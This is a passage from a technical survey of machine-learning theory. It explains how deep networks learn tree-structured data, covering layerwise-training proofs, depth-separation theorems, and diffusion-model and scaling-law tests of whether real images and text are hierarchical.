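In the original model, the first b leaves always belong together, whereas a reader of a real sentence has to work out which words form a phrase. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) allows each symbol to produce either two or three symbols. A three-level tree can then have between 8 and 27 leaves, and a sentence of 16 symbols can have any of 96 tree shapes. The grouping is also locally ambiguous, because a triple abc may come from a single symbol, or ab may come from one symbol while c starts the next group.

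Parley and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns the rules from sentences labelled only with their root symbol. It infers the lowest-level rules from how strongly pairs and triples of neighbouring symbols correlate with the root, then replaces each group with its hidden symbol and repeats the process one level up. The correlations also help resolve the local ambiguities. The number of examples the algorithm needs grows as a power of the number of rules and of the size of the alphabet. The number that deep convolutional networks and transformers needed matched this prediction.

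In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) constructed transformers for a class of grammars with a fixed number of levels. These transformers put almost all their probability on grammatical next words. The number of layers is proportional to the number of levels, and the number of units grows with the number of tree shapes and with the square of the number of rules. They set the attention weights by hand, so the construction doesn't show that training would find them, and it doesn't rule out a transformer with fewer layers.

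### One block or two

*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) compares different depths directly, using a related model, the Random Language Model, which Eric DeGiuli introduced in 2019. In this model, a symbol can turn into any pair of symbols, each with its own random probability, rather than into one of m equally likely groups. A parameter β controls how unequal these probabilities are. The number of pairs each symbol effectively uses grows with the alphabet when β is below 2 (a dense grammar) and stays small when β is above 2 (a sparse grammar).

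The transformers had to predict the fourth symbol of a four-symbol sequence from a two-level tree, given the first three. For a dense grammar with β = 1.2, they learned in two stages. They first learned to use the third symbol, the sibling of the fourth, in a time proportional to q. After a long plateau, in a time proportional to q³, they also learned to use the first two symbols, which are related to the fourth only through the root. For a sparse grammar with β = 6, they learned everything at once, in a time proportional to √q.

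They then trained one-block and two-block transformers on the same grammars. A block is an attention step followed by a small two-layer network. At β = 2, the borderline between the two kinds of grammar, both transformers learned equally fast at first, but the one-block transformer stalled before reaching the lowest possible loss, which the two-block transformer did reach. At β = 6 they performed alike throughout training. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta explain that denser grammars require a network to combine two hidden symbols, an intermediate step that a single block can't do well enough and that sparse grammars don't require.

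In the random hierarchy model, depth brings no advantage when the number of synonyms, m, is 1. Every class then has a single data point, and the formulas for two-layer and deep networks both give n_c. A gap between them appears only as m grows.

This is the most direct evidence so far that the value of depth depends on the grammar, but it is preliminary. The runs at β = 2 used a smaller model than those at β = 6, and there was no paired run inside the dense range. The one-block transformer also fell short of the best possible loss on sequences of only four symbols, which is weak evidence of how the gap would grow on longer ones.

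### Context and memory

A language model also has to generate text, using only a limited window of earlier text. Gaitonde and colleagues studied this problem in May 2026 with the broadcast process as the language. Their models generate the leaves from left to right, and each new stretch depends only on the previous b^w leaves, where w is smaller than the height h.

With two symbols and bλ² above 1, such a model reproduces short stretches of the language correctly but not the text as a whole. The variance of the number of pluses less the number of minuses is proportional to n(bλ²)^h in the true language, but only to n(bλ²)^w in the generated text. For b = 3, λ = 0.9 and h = 8, a context of 243 of the 6,561 leaves (w = 5) makes the variance about 14 times too small, apart from a constant factor. The generated text is like a long review that never reaches an overall verdict. The variance matches,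 up to a constant factor, only if the context covers a fixed fraction of the whole text. The trained transformers followed these predictions closely.

In a second language, each child node takes a random colour different from its parent's. A sequence of leaf colours is valid only if some colouring of the whole tree could have produced it. With three colours, four children per node and six levels, transformers with short contexts almost never generated a valid sequence.

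A small working memory solves both problems. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that a model that can store about log n bits between steps can sample from the language exactly, because it only needs to remember the symbols on the path from the root to its current position. The same property lets a constant-depth circuit generate the leaves of a tree even when it can't infer the root. In experiments, transformers with such a memory and a context of only 64 symbols came close to the true statistics for 6,561 leaves.

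The researchers wrote the correct memory contents into the training data, so these transformers learned to use hidden symbols they were given, whereas the 2023 networks had to discover such symbols from the labels. The comparison also varied context length and the presence of a memory, not the number of layers.

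## Proofs about networks trained by gradient descent, 2018 to 2026

The experiments on the random hierarchy model measured how many examples trained networks needed. Proving such a number is harder because the weights in all layers change at the same time. Most proofs avoid this problem by assuming layerwise training, in which the layers are trained one after another. Each step then involves only a small network, which mathematicians know how to analyse.

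### Clustering patches, 2018

*A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2018) contains an early proof of this kind, for images generated by a process much like the later random hierarchy model. A label generates a tiny image whose "pixels" are categories such as sky or grass. Each category then generates a patch of finer categories, such as edges and corners, and the last step produces real pixels. Each category has a fixed number of possible patches, and no two categories share a patch.

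The algorithm works upward from the pixels. It clusters patches that look alike, trains a two-layer network on the clusters to predict the label, and keeps only the lower layer, which turns each patch into a list of numbers. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that patches of the same category get nearly the same list and patches of different categories get clearly different ones, although the algorithm is never given the categories.

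Each category has a map of where it appears more often in positive images than in negative ones. If sky tends to appear at the top of positive images more often than negative ones, so does every patch that can represent sky. Gradient descent changes the numbers representing a patch by an amount that depends only on this map, so all the sky patches change by the same amount. The next round of clustering then merges them, and the algorithm repeats the procedure one level up.

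The proof uses the exact gradient over all possible images, so it does not bound the number of training examples needed. It also requires that no category's map be a weighted sum of the other maps, which excludes a blank map. The theorem therefore does not cover labels that behave like parity, where every category is equally common in both classes at every position.

The algorithm also worked on photographs, which do not satisfy these assumptions. On CIFAR-10, two rounds followed by a small trained classifier reached 73.4 per cent accuracy, against 75.9 for an ordinary convolutional network. Replacing the trained step with random projections lowered accuracy to 58.6 per cent, so most of the benefit came from using the labels to decide which patches belong together.

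### Errors that later layers repair, 2020

Layerwise training has a weakness, because nothing corrects a layer once it is finished. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, illustrate this with the target

S + 0.1(S + x₃²)², where S = x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴.

Ideally, a network would first compute S and then use it to build the square. But a first stage limited to polynomials of degree four will fit the whole label as well as it can. The second part of the target expands to 0.1S² + 0.2Sx₃² + 0.1x₃⁴. The last term has degree four, and the middle term can be partly fit by 1.8x₃², because S averages 9 when the inputs are standard Gaussian. The first stage therefore learns a mixture of S and powers of x₃, and the next stage builds on the wrong feature.

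If all the layers keep training together, the upper layers gradually fit the square. The unexplained part of the target then comes closer to S, and the lower layers drop the stray x₃ terms. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction.

A variant of gradient descent on random batches that trains all layers provably learns a class of targets that are themselves deep networks, with units that square their input. The inputs may be Gaussian or come from certain mixtures of Gaussians. The number of examples and steps it needs grows only as a power of n. For a target with L layers, kernel methods and other fixed-feature methods need at least about n^(c·2^L) examples or steps, where c is a positive constant. So do two-layer networks whose nonlinear function is a polynomial of degree at most 2^L. This lower bound does not cover two-layer networks of max(0, x) units or networks with three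 or more layers.

The theorem also requires what Allen-Zhu and Li call an information gap, meaning that each further layer of the target contributes much less to the label than the one before. They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75 per cent of the images correctly, and going from seven layers to eight raises accuracy by less than one percentage point.

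The number of layers in the target may grow with n, but it must grow more slowly than log log n. For a billion inputs, log₂ log₂ n is about 5, so the theorem covers deep targets only in a very limited sense.

Their evidence from ordinary networks consists mainly of pictures of filters. They trained only the first layer of an image network for 80 passes through the data, by which point its filters had stopped improving. After they began training the other layers too, the first layer's filters improved again.

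### Nested functions of Gaussian inputs, 2025

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, compared kernels, two-layer networks and three-layer networks on the same target. Its n inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the label depends on them in three steps:

- The first step takes n^a different weighted sums of the inputs, z₁, z₂ and so on, where a is between 0 and 1.
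- The second applies a polynomial P of degree k to each z, adds up the results and divides by the square root of their number. This gives a single score s.
- The third computes the label g(s), for some function g.

In their main example, a = ½, P is a cubic polynomial and g is the S-shaped function tanh. With 10,000 inputs there are 100 weighted sums. Up to constant factors, the number of examples each method needs is then:

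| Method | Examples to begin learning | What it learns at that point | Examples for the next improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 10⁸ | the part of degree 2 | 10¹² |
| Two-layer network | 10⁶ | the parts of degree 2 and 3 | 10¹² |
| Three-layer network | 10⁶ | the whole function | none needed |

A kernel method treats all 10,000 inputs alike. It needs about 10⁸ examples to fit products of two inputs, because there are about that many such products, and about 10¹² examples to fit products of three.

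A two-layer network can do better because its first layer can find the 100 weighted sums. Describing them takes 100 × 10,000 weights, hence the figure of 10⁶. The network then works with 100 variables instead of 10,000, and a cubic polynomial in 100 variables has on the order of 10⁶ coefficients. But only the output weights are left to adjust, so the network now behaves like a fixed-feature method. The next part of tanh(s) has degree 6 in the z's, and fitting it takes about 100⁶, or 10¹², examples.

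A three-layer network can use its second layer to compute s. It then only has to fit tanh, a function of one variable, which takes very few examples.

The theorem proves that the three-layer network succeeds under a particular training procedure. Training starts with a few steps of gradient descent on the first layer, using fresh batches of data. The second layer then gets a single large gradient step, rescaled to allow for correlations between the first layer's outputs, and regression fits the output weights. With about n^(1+a) samples for the first layer and n^(ka) for the second, the error shrinks to zero as n grows. Without the rescaling, the number for the second layer rises to n^(2ka), which would be 10¹² in the example.

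The limit on kernels is a theorem, but the limit on two-layer networks comes from the informal argument about output weights, so the separation between two and three layers is not fully proved.

Dandi and colleagues also had to assume that the label has some linear correlation with the score s and that P has a quadratic part. A label such as the sign of s₁s₂s₃, for three different scores, is another form of the parity problem and violates the first condition. For the proof, they gave every z the same weight in s and excluded some shapes of g.

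For targets with more stages, they proved only that one layer can find the next stage's feature if the layers below have found theirs perfectly. They expect the dimension to fall from n to n^a and then to smaller powers of n, with a separate resource requirement for each step. Nobody has yet proved that errors stay small from stage to stage when the layers learn their features imperfectly.

The simulations omitted most of the special training steps. Kernel methods began to beat guessing at about n²/2 examples, and the networks did so at about n^1.5. The three-layer network reached a lower error than any two-layer network is expected to reach, whether its layers were trained one after another or all at once.

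### Labels at every level, 2026

The hypothesis is meant to explain networks much deeper than three layers. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) covers hierarchies whose number of levels can grow as a power of the input length, but the learner gets much more help.

Each training example comes with a complete list of labels, from very simple to very complex. For a photograph, the simplest might be "this pixel is red", followed by "curved line" and "dark region", then "wheel" and "window", and finally "car". A first-level label is the sign of a polynomial in the input, with degree at most some constant K. A higher-level label is the same kind of function of lower-level labels. The labels are not marked by level, and the inputs can have any distribution.

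The learner is a residual network. Each block's output weights start at zero, so the block at first passes its input on unchanged. Training goes through the blocks in order and adjusts only the current block's output weights, while its other weights keep their random starting values. Each step is therefore a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a suboptimal point.

The first block learns the first-level labels. Further blocks then push the outputs for these labels closer to +1 and −1. This helps because the second-level labels are simple functions of the exact first-level labels, but may not be simple functions of rough estimates of them. When the estimates are accurate enough, the next block learns the second-level labels, and so on. Daniely proved that the network's size and the number of examples needed grow only as powers of the number of labels, the input length and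 1/error.

With a million training examples, the theorem requires more than 500 blocks per level for the cleaning, even under the most favourable values of its constants. That many blocks is sufficient for the proof, but real training may need far fewer.

The earlier models that networks provably learn could all be computed by circuits of depth proportional to log n. Daniely's class includes the result of any efficient computation, because the output of every step can serve as a label. Complexity theorists generally believe, but have not proved, that some efficient computations need great depth. Daniely does not prove that a shallow method fails when given the same labels.

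### The argument from human teachers

Daniely defends the assumption of complete lists of labels, which sounds unrealistic, by arguing that people supply something like them. Early programmers tried to write down the rules by which people recognise a car, and failed because nobody has access to those rules. Machine learning replaced the rules with examples of cars. Daniely places modern datasets between written rules and plain examples. Someone who labels wheels, windows and shadows as well as cars reveals parts of the procedure the brain uses, without being able to describe the whole. He sees the internet as a vast collection of such parts, and suggests that language models succeed partly because the parts form a hierarchy.

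Daniely models the brain as a circuit with r layers of d neurons, where each neuron depends on at most K neurons in the layer below. The circuit could compute something as complicated as a cryptographic function, which would probably be impossible to learn from the final label alone. In his model, the teacher also supplies many extra labels for each layer. Each is a majority vote among k randomly chosen neurons, some of them counted with reversed sign. Daniely proved that enough of these labels almost certainly form a hierarchy that his network can learn.

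The number of labels per layer must exceed k²·d·log N, ignoring smaller factors. With d = 1,000 neurons per layer, votes of k = 3 neurons and N = 1 million possible inputs, this is about 124,000 labels per layer, and every training example needs all of them. Daniely acknowledges that real examples usually come with only one of their correct labels and leaves that case to future work.

The assumption of random votes is also generous. It spreads the labels evenly over all the neurons in every layer, whereas people may have no words for most of what happens in the early stages of vision. The theorem shows that teachers could make deep learning easy by describing enough intermediate steps, but it doesn't show that they do. Other explanations of deep learning's success on unlabelled data remain open.

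### Learning the random hierarchy model with one label

In the random hierarchy model, the only label the learner gets is the class at the top of the tree. Ren and colleagues proved that about m^h examples are enough, and their proof shows how a deep convolutional network can discover the hidden levels from this label alone.

Training starts at the lowest level, where the first layer learns to predict the class from only the first group of b leaves in each example. The layer computes fixed random features of these leaves, which are sines and cosines of random weighted sums, and training adjusts a single matrix of weights applied to the features. As in Daniely's proof, this training problem is convex.

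The best prediction for a group is the share of each class among the examples that begin with it. In the small grammar with two classes and three hidden symbols, the layer turns the three groups for A into approximately (1, 0), those for B into (½, ½) and those for C into (0, 1). These vectors stand in for the hidden symbols, whose names the network never learns. The same weights work at every position because the grammar's rules are the same at every position. The second layer then receives a sequence of these vectors that is b times shorter than the original input.

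The number of examples needed comes from comparing the differences between the stand-ins with the sampling noise, as in the counting argument of Cagnetta and colleagues. A layer whose groups lie l levels below the class needs about m^l examples. For m = 8 and three levels, the three layers need examples in the ratio 512:64:8, so the lowest level accounts for most of the total.

Small errors in one layer do not ruin the next. The random features map nearby inputs to nearly the same point and distant inputs to nearly perpendicular directions, so small differences between synonyms shrink. The accuracy a layer needs depends only logarithmically on the accuracy the layer above it needs.

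### Three conditions for chaining layers

Ren and colleagues extract from the proof an informal principle. Layerwise training can learn a hierarchical target under three conditions:

- The label correlates with the lower-level parts of the target. Otherwise the first layer has nothing to learn from.
- The signal that the lower layers receive from the label is clean, so that fitting it does not make them absorb pieces of the higher-level structure.
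- The lower-level features are weakly identifiable. A layer that predicts the label as well as it can must end up with features that the next layer can use, though they need not be the original ones.

Parity violates the first condition, and Allen-Zhu and Li's target with the stray x₃ terms violates the second. In the random hierarchy model, the signal is clean because, once the first group's symbols are known, the rest of the variation in the layer's input gives no further information about the class. The third condition also holds in this model because non-synonyms have different class probabilities. Ren and colleagues describe the three conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and training can sometimes succeed without a clean signal, as it does with backward feature correction.

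The proof requires the designer of the network to know the branching factor b, because the filters must cover exactly one group at a time. It also requires non-synonyms to differ by enough at every level, which Ren and colleagues verified for random rules only when m, q and b grow roughly as log n. The estimate of "about m^h" examples also omits large factors. For m = q = 8, b = 2 and three levels, their formula gives at least 12 million examples even if every unspecified constant is 1 and the logarithms are left out, while the whole data set has 16.8 million. The factors matter less on taller trees: with four levels, the same calculation gives 134 million examples, while the data set has 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

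The theorem concerns only the deep network, so the failure of shallow networks on this model remains a conjecture.

### Deep quadratic functions

A month later, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved both halves for a different target. Its inputs are n = 2^h independent random bits, each plus or minus one. For eight inputs, the basic version of the function is

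f(x) = (1/√3) · [ ½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ].

Each level of products contributes a third of the variance. Other functions in the class pair the inputs, and then the products, in a different order that the learner does not know. Ren, Wang and Lee call the functions in this class deep quadratic functions because every level multiplies pairs of terms from the level below.

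The first layer of their network has a weight for each input and each product of two inputs. Training adjusts these weights one at a time by gradient descent until the loss stops falling, and resets a weight to zero if it remains small. The product x₁x₂ keeps its weight because its correlation with the label is ½/√3, or 0.29, while x₁x₃ has zero correlation and its weight is reset to zero. Four of the 28 possible pairs keep their weights.

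The second layer receives the eight inputs and the four surviving products and again multiplies every pair. Multiplying x₁x₂ by x₃x₄ gives x₁x₂x₃x₄, which has a correlation of 0.41 with the label, while x₁x₂x₅x₆ has none. The third layer multiplies the two products of four inputs to get the product of all eight. When two pairs produce the same product, the one that training reaches first accounts for all of the correlation, so the second keeps a weight of zero and the network doesn't fill up with copies.

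With 1,024 inputs, training tries about 2.1 million combinations per layer, whereas a search through all products of inputs would have to try 2^1024. This reduction depends on the label including the intermediate products. If the label were only the last term, x₁x₂…x_n, it would be a parity, and training would keep no combinations in the first layer.

The positive theorem covers a larger class, which Ren, Wang and Lee call hierarchical staircase functions. Every product in such a function must be obtainable by multiplying a few factors, each of which is either a single input or a smaller product that also appears in the function. A simple example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …. The number of examples needed grows as a power of n if the function has a moderate number of terms and no coefficient is too small.

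For deep quadratic functions, however, that power is about 10, so with 1,024 inputs the formula gives around 10³⁵ examples. A direct estimate is less than a million, which should be enough to distinguish the weakest products, whose correlation with the label is 0.014, from chance among 2.1 million candidates.

### Why a few layers are not enough

Ren, Wang and Lee's negative theorem applies to networks with a constant number of layers, a number of units at most polynomial in n, smooth activation functions and bounded weights. When n is large, every such network has a root-mean-square error of at least ¼ on every deep quadratic function, compared with an error of 1 for always answering zero.

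The proof approximates the network with a polynomial. In a tanh network with random inputs, for example, the input to each unit almost always stays within an interval whose length grows only as a power of log n. On such an interval, a polynomial of moderate degree p closely approximates tanh. Replacing tanh with this polynomial in each of three layers turns the network into a polynomial of degree p³. Since p also grows only as a power of log n, p³ is much smaller than √n when n is large.

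Terms that multiply at least √n inputs account for at least a third of a deep quadratic function's variance. When the inputs are independent random bits, a polynomial of degree below √n is uncorrelated with all of these terms, so it cannot explain that share of the variance. The argument fails for networks with log₂ n layers, because even squaring in every layer reaches degree n.

The difficult part of the proof is handling the rare cases in which a unit's input leaves its interval. Outside the interval the polynomial can become enormous, and a chain of such polynomials could make the average error large even though these cases are very unlikely. Ren, Wang and Lee choose the intervals one layer at a time, starting from the top, and make the lower ones wide enough that these cases are too rare to add much to the average error.

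The lower bound is false without the conditions on the network. Smoothness excludes max(0, x), and the bound on the weights excludes steep smooth functions that approximate it. With max(0, x) units, a two-layer network can multiply k numbers, each 1 or −1, using about k units. Each level of a deep quadratic function then takes about n units, and the whole function takes about n log₂ n, or roughly 10,000 for 1,024 inputs.

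The weights must also be small enough that no layer stretches a vector by more than a tiny power of n. With two hidden layers, the exponent must be below 1/4,096, so for a billion inputs the limit is a factor of about 1.005. Under common initializations, the maximum stretch has a bound that does not grow with n, but training may increase it.

The theorem therefore separates depths only among networks of a restricted kind. It does not establish whether gradient descent on an ordinary two-layer network would find the solution with 10,000 units. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the network would have to find products of hundreds of inputs without first building smaller products.

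The learner isn't an ordinary network either, because it lists all products of two features and selects among them. Ren, Wang and Lee show that one can convert the trained learner into an ordinary network with h + 3 layers that meets all the conditions of the negative theorem except the limit on depth. They leave training all layers of an ordinary network at once to future work.

This is the first proof that a network whose depth grows with log n can learn efficiently where networks of every constant depth fail. But the inputs are independent, as in Li and Mossel's setting, so the target is hierarchical but the data are not.

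### A detectable signal at every stage

Two further papers of 2026 replace gradient descent with a simpler calculation, which makes it easier to see what each layer needs. For every pair of current features, the calculation takes the average over the training examples of

label × first feature × second feature.

These averages form a square matrix. Its leading eigenvectors are the combinations of features whose squares correlate most strongly with the label, and the next layer uses these combinations as its features.

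For the deep quadratic function of eight bits, the entry for x₁ and x₂ is 0.29, and the entry for x₁ and x₃ is zero. One leading eigenvector is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, whose square is 1 + x₁x₂. A nonlinear unit that receives this combination can therefore supply the product x₁x₂ for the next stage.

*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a quadratic function of quadratic functions. With 100 Gaussian inputs, the label is a quadratic function of ten intermediate functions, each quadratic in the inputs. The label has degree 4 in the inputs, so a kernel method needs on the order of 100⁴, or 10⁸, examples. Finding the ten intermediate functions should take about 100^2.5, or 100,000, examples, and the remaining step needs few more.

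In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error fell at about the predicted number of examples. With 100 inputs and a million examples, ten eigenvalues of the table were separated from the rest, one for each hidden function. The proof is incomplete. Tabanelli and colleagues bound the signal along the true hidden directions when there are fewer than about n^(1/3) of them, but they only conjecture that the method recovers those directions. Their analysis of the second stage assumes that the first succeeded perfectly.

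Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, connect the calculation to neural networks. If the starting weights are tiny, and those of each layer are much smaller than those of the layer below, early layerwise gradient descent approximately strengthens the leading eigenvectors of this table. Interactions of more than two features matter much less, because M independent features form on the order of M^k combinations of k features, so a random starting direction has a squared overlap of only about M^(−k) with the useful one.

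By this argument, for depth to help, each stage of the target must correlate with the label through one or two current features at a time. That correlation must exceed the chance correlations in a finite sample, which grow with the effective number of features in the current layer. A layer that finds the right features therefore helps the next one by leaving fewer directions to search and by turning a high-degree function of the inputs into a low-degree function of the features. If a stage has no such correlation, as with parity, this process finds no useful features, however many layers follow.

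The spectral method had a lower error than layerwise gradient descent on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) when examples and training steps were few. This supports the method as a description of early learning. It is less informative about long training of all layers together, because it finishes each layer before starting the next and so cannot include the backward corrections that Allen-Zhu and Li described.

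## Whether real data have the assumed hierarchy

The proofs about trained networks concern data or labels that are hierarchical by construction. They explain the success of deep learning on photographs and text only if these have a similar hierarchy. We have general reasons to expect that they do, since physical processes run in chains of simple steps, species descend from common ancestors, and people describe what they see through intermediate concepts. Since 2024, researchers have also looked in real data for statistical patterns that a tree-structured model would produce and simpler models would not.

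### Adding noise to photographs and removing it

For images, the tests use a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate pictures by removing noise. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to a photograph for t steps, up to a maximum of T = 1,000, and then used the model to remove it. With little noise, a leopard comes back as a leopard with slightly different eyes, but with more noise it comes back as another animal that keeps some of its details, such as a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, or a butterfly with its colours and black spots.

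To measure this, they regenerated 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without class labels. They showed each original and its regenerated version to ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier whose top five guesses include the right label 96.9 per cent of the time, and compared the activity of every layer on the two images. The similarity of the final outputs, which determine the class, dropped sharply near t = T/2. Beyond that point, the new image is hardly more likely than chance to have the original's class. In the first layers, the similarity fell smoothly from the start. The two images were therefore most similar in class before the drop and in low-level features after it. Three other classifiers gave the same pattern.

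The crossing of the similarity curves is better evidence for a hierarchy than the drop. As a control, Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the experiment on points from two Gaussian clusters, which have a class but no intermediate features. The class again changed abruptly, but similarity fell in all layers at the same time and the curves did not cross.

However, the control has no levels, and a process with only two stages, in which each class draws on a shared set of parts and textures, might also make the curves cross. The measurement assumes that the layers of a trained classifier correspond to levels in the data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that classes share low-level features, but weak evidence about how many levels lie between those features and the classes.

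### The tipping point in a tree

In the random hierarchy model, belief propagation can calculate exactly what the best possible noise remover would do. Suppose it gives the right symbol at each leaf probability p and spreads the rest evenly over the other symbols. It identifies the parent correctly if it reads all b children correctly, which has probability p^b. Otherwise it has a wrong group, but the rules allow only a fraction f = m/q^(b−1) of all groups, so it can discard most of the wrong ones. The average probability of the right symbol one level up is then about

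p^b / (p^b + f(1 − p^b)).

The full formula adds a small term for wrong groups that happen to be synonyms of the right one. With b = 2, q = 32 and m = 8, a quarter of all groups are allowed, and the full formula gives these probabilities of the right symbol, in per cent:

| Levels above the leaves | Clearer leaves | Noisier leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 25 |
| 3 | 47 | 18 |
| 6 | 74 | 7 |
| 10 | 97 | 3 |

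Above a threshold of 29 per cent, each level corrects some of the errors below it, and the class of a tall tree is almost certain. Below the threshold, errors multiply until the class can be guessed only at the chance rate of one in 32. The leaves have no such threshold because each noisy leaf is still direct evidence of its own original value, so some leaves survive even when the class has changed.

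The class changes suddenly only if bf is below 1. When the leaves are almost certain, an error probability of e at each leaf becomes about bf·e one level up, so if bf is above 1, even slight noise makes the class of a tall tree unrecoverable. Most of the 2023 experiments on the random hierarchy model used b = 2 and f = 1, so bf was 2. If photographs come from such a tree, the sudden change in their class suggests that its rules allow only a small share of the possible combinations.

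### Changes that come in blocks

A tree also predicts which parts of an image or text change together. When a hidden symbol high in the tree changes, all the leaves below it tend to change too. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) calculated that the blocks of leaves that change together are largest when the noise is at the tipping point. With less noise only low-level symbols change, and with more noise the parts of the tree lose their connection to one another.

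They tested the prediction on 300 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), using a diffusion model that hides words and fills them in. They made 50 random choices of hidden tokens at each noise level. The distance over which changes were correlated peaked at seven or eight tokens, when about 60 per cent of the tokens were hidden. For ImageNet photographs, they divided each image into 7 × 7 patches and described each patch with a network trained to match images with captions. The blocks of patches that changed together were largest at 60 to 70 per cent of the full noising time, when the class changes.

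Many models without a hierarchy also produce correlations between nearby pixels or nearby words. The researchers ran the same calculation on a Gaussian random field, a random image whose correlations fade gradually with distance. In this field the blocks kept growing until the last noising step, with no earlier peak. The peak is harder to explain without hidden causes than the correlations are.

In text, though, the range is only seven or eight tokens, about the length of a phrase, whereas in theory it should grow without limit at the tipping point as the tree gets taller. The evidence also covers only the structure that a trained diffusion model has learned, which may not be all the structure in the text. The researchers add that real grammar probably needs models in which the meaning of a part depends on its context, which it does not in their tree.

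### How far correlations reach in text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did not assume a tree. They started from two measurements on a body of text:

- The correlation between tokens r positions apart shrinks as r^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the r tokens before it, approaches its minimum as r^(−γ).

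The argument resembles the one for finding synonyms by counting. Correlations estimated from P tokens of training text have a sampling error of about P^(−1/2). A model can detect the correlation at distance r only if r^(−β) is larger than this, so its useful context reaches back about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that reach, its loss exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to

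P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, β is 0.94 and γ is 0.265, which gives 0.141. Halving the excess loss should therefore take about 40 times as much text for the stories and about 140 times as much for Wikipedia. Transformers trained from scratch on different amounts of text matched both exponents within the error bars over most of the range.

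Trees produce power laws of this kind. In the broadcast process, two leaves whose closest common ancestor is ℓ levels up have a correlation of λ^(2ℓ) and are about b^ℓ positions apart, so correlation falls with distance as a power law with exponent β, where λ² = b^(−β). But other processes can produce power laws too, so a power law in real data is consistent with a hierarchy but does not show that one exists.

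The same formula allows a rough comparison with the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Since bλ² equals b^(1−β), the threshold corresponds to β = 1, and smaller values of β lie above it. If text were a broadcast process, the stories (0.88 ± 0.06) would lie slightly above the threshold, and the estimate for Wikipedia (0.94 ± 0.16) would be too uncertain to place on either side. The comparison is only an analogy, but it does not suggest that ordinary text falls below the threshold, where simple counts fail and depth has its clearest advantage.

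Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect shallow networks, kernel methods and models based on counting short sequences to learn more slowly, because they would make poor use of the available context. The researchers did not test this prediction. Even with their largest training sets, the useful context reached back only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, so the experiments provide little evidence about the structure of whole documents.

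### A language model shaped like a tree

*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct test by fitting a tree to text and measuring how well it predicts the next token. Its "tree-grams" combine neighbouring tokens, then neighbouring combinations, in about log₂ n layers for a context of n tokens. Unlike the random hierarchy model, tree-grams learn what their hidden nodes represent.

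On 529 million tokens of TinyStories, tree-grams predicted about as well as possible with contexts of up to roughly eight tokens. They did much better than every other method except large neural language models, and outperformed shallow transformers with the same number of parameters. With longer contexts, up to the 32 tokens tested, they did worse than deep transformers.

The model therefore reaches its limit at about the same length as the blocks of correlated changes in the diffusion experiments, although the two tests used different texts and methods. A fixed tree may be too rigid for longer passages. In a story, for instance, a pronoun may refer to a character introduced three sentences earlier, and no single way of merging neighbours suits every sentence. But Das and colleagues caution that the limit may instead come from a poor method of training tree-grams.

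The shape of the tree mattered little. Seven shapes, some merging tokens mainly on the left and others mainly on the right, reached nearly the same loss. When the model could select from 36,720 shapes, it concentrated on a small number, but which ones it selected depended on the random starting point. Removing about 95 per cent of the possible merges at each level barely affected its predictions. The experiment supports combining short stretches of text in stages, but not the stronger idea that text has one particular tree for the model to learn.

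### Shallow networks with deep teachers

The opposing evidence mostly concerns depth. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013), Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to reproduce the outputs of deep ones instead of the original labels. The shallow networks became as accurate as some of the deep models, in some cases with the same number of parameters. Shallow networks trained directly on the labels did not reach that accuracy.

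This result counts against the need for depth to represent those functions, but it supports the idea that depth helps in learning them, because the shallow student needed a deep teacher to find the solution. It doesn't show whether the data are hierarchical.

The result did not carry over to harder image tasks. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with much better teachers. These combined the best deep convolutional networks, and the students had about as many parameters as the teachers. The students could be shallower, but they needed several convolutional layers to come close to the teachers' accuracy.

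### Small patches and tables

In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge trained an image classifier that scores each patch of 33 × 33 pixels separately and averages the scores, without using the positions of the patches. ImageNet photographs are usually given to networks at 224 × 224 pixels. The classifier's top five predictions included the right label for 87.6 per cent of them. The figure for a modern 50-layer ResNet, which uses the whole image, is 95.4 per cent.

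The patch classifier's success is evidence against the need for the upper levels of a hierarchy, at least for these labels, but not against depth, since the classifier is itself a deep network. It analyses each small block separately and tallies the results. Huang and Mossel proved that this design fails on tall trees below the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Since it mostly succeeds on photographs, many small patches apparently carry strong evidence of a photograph's label, as they would above the threshold.

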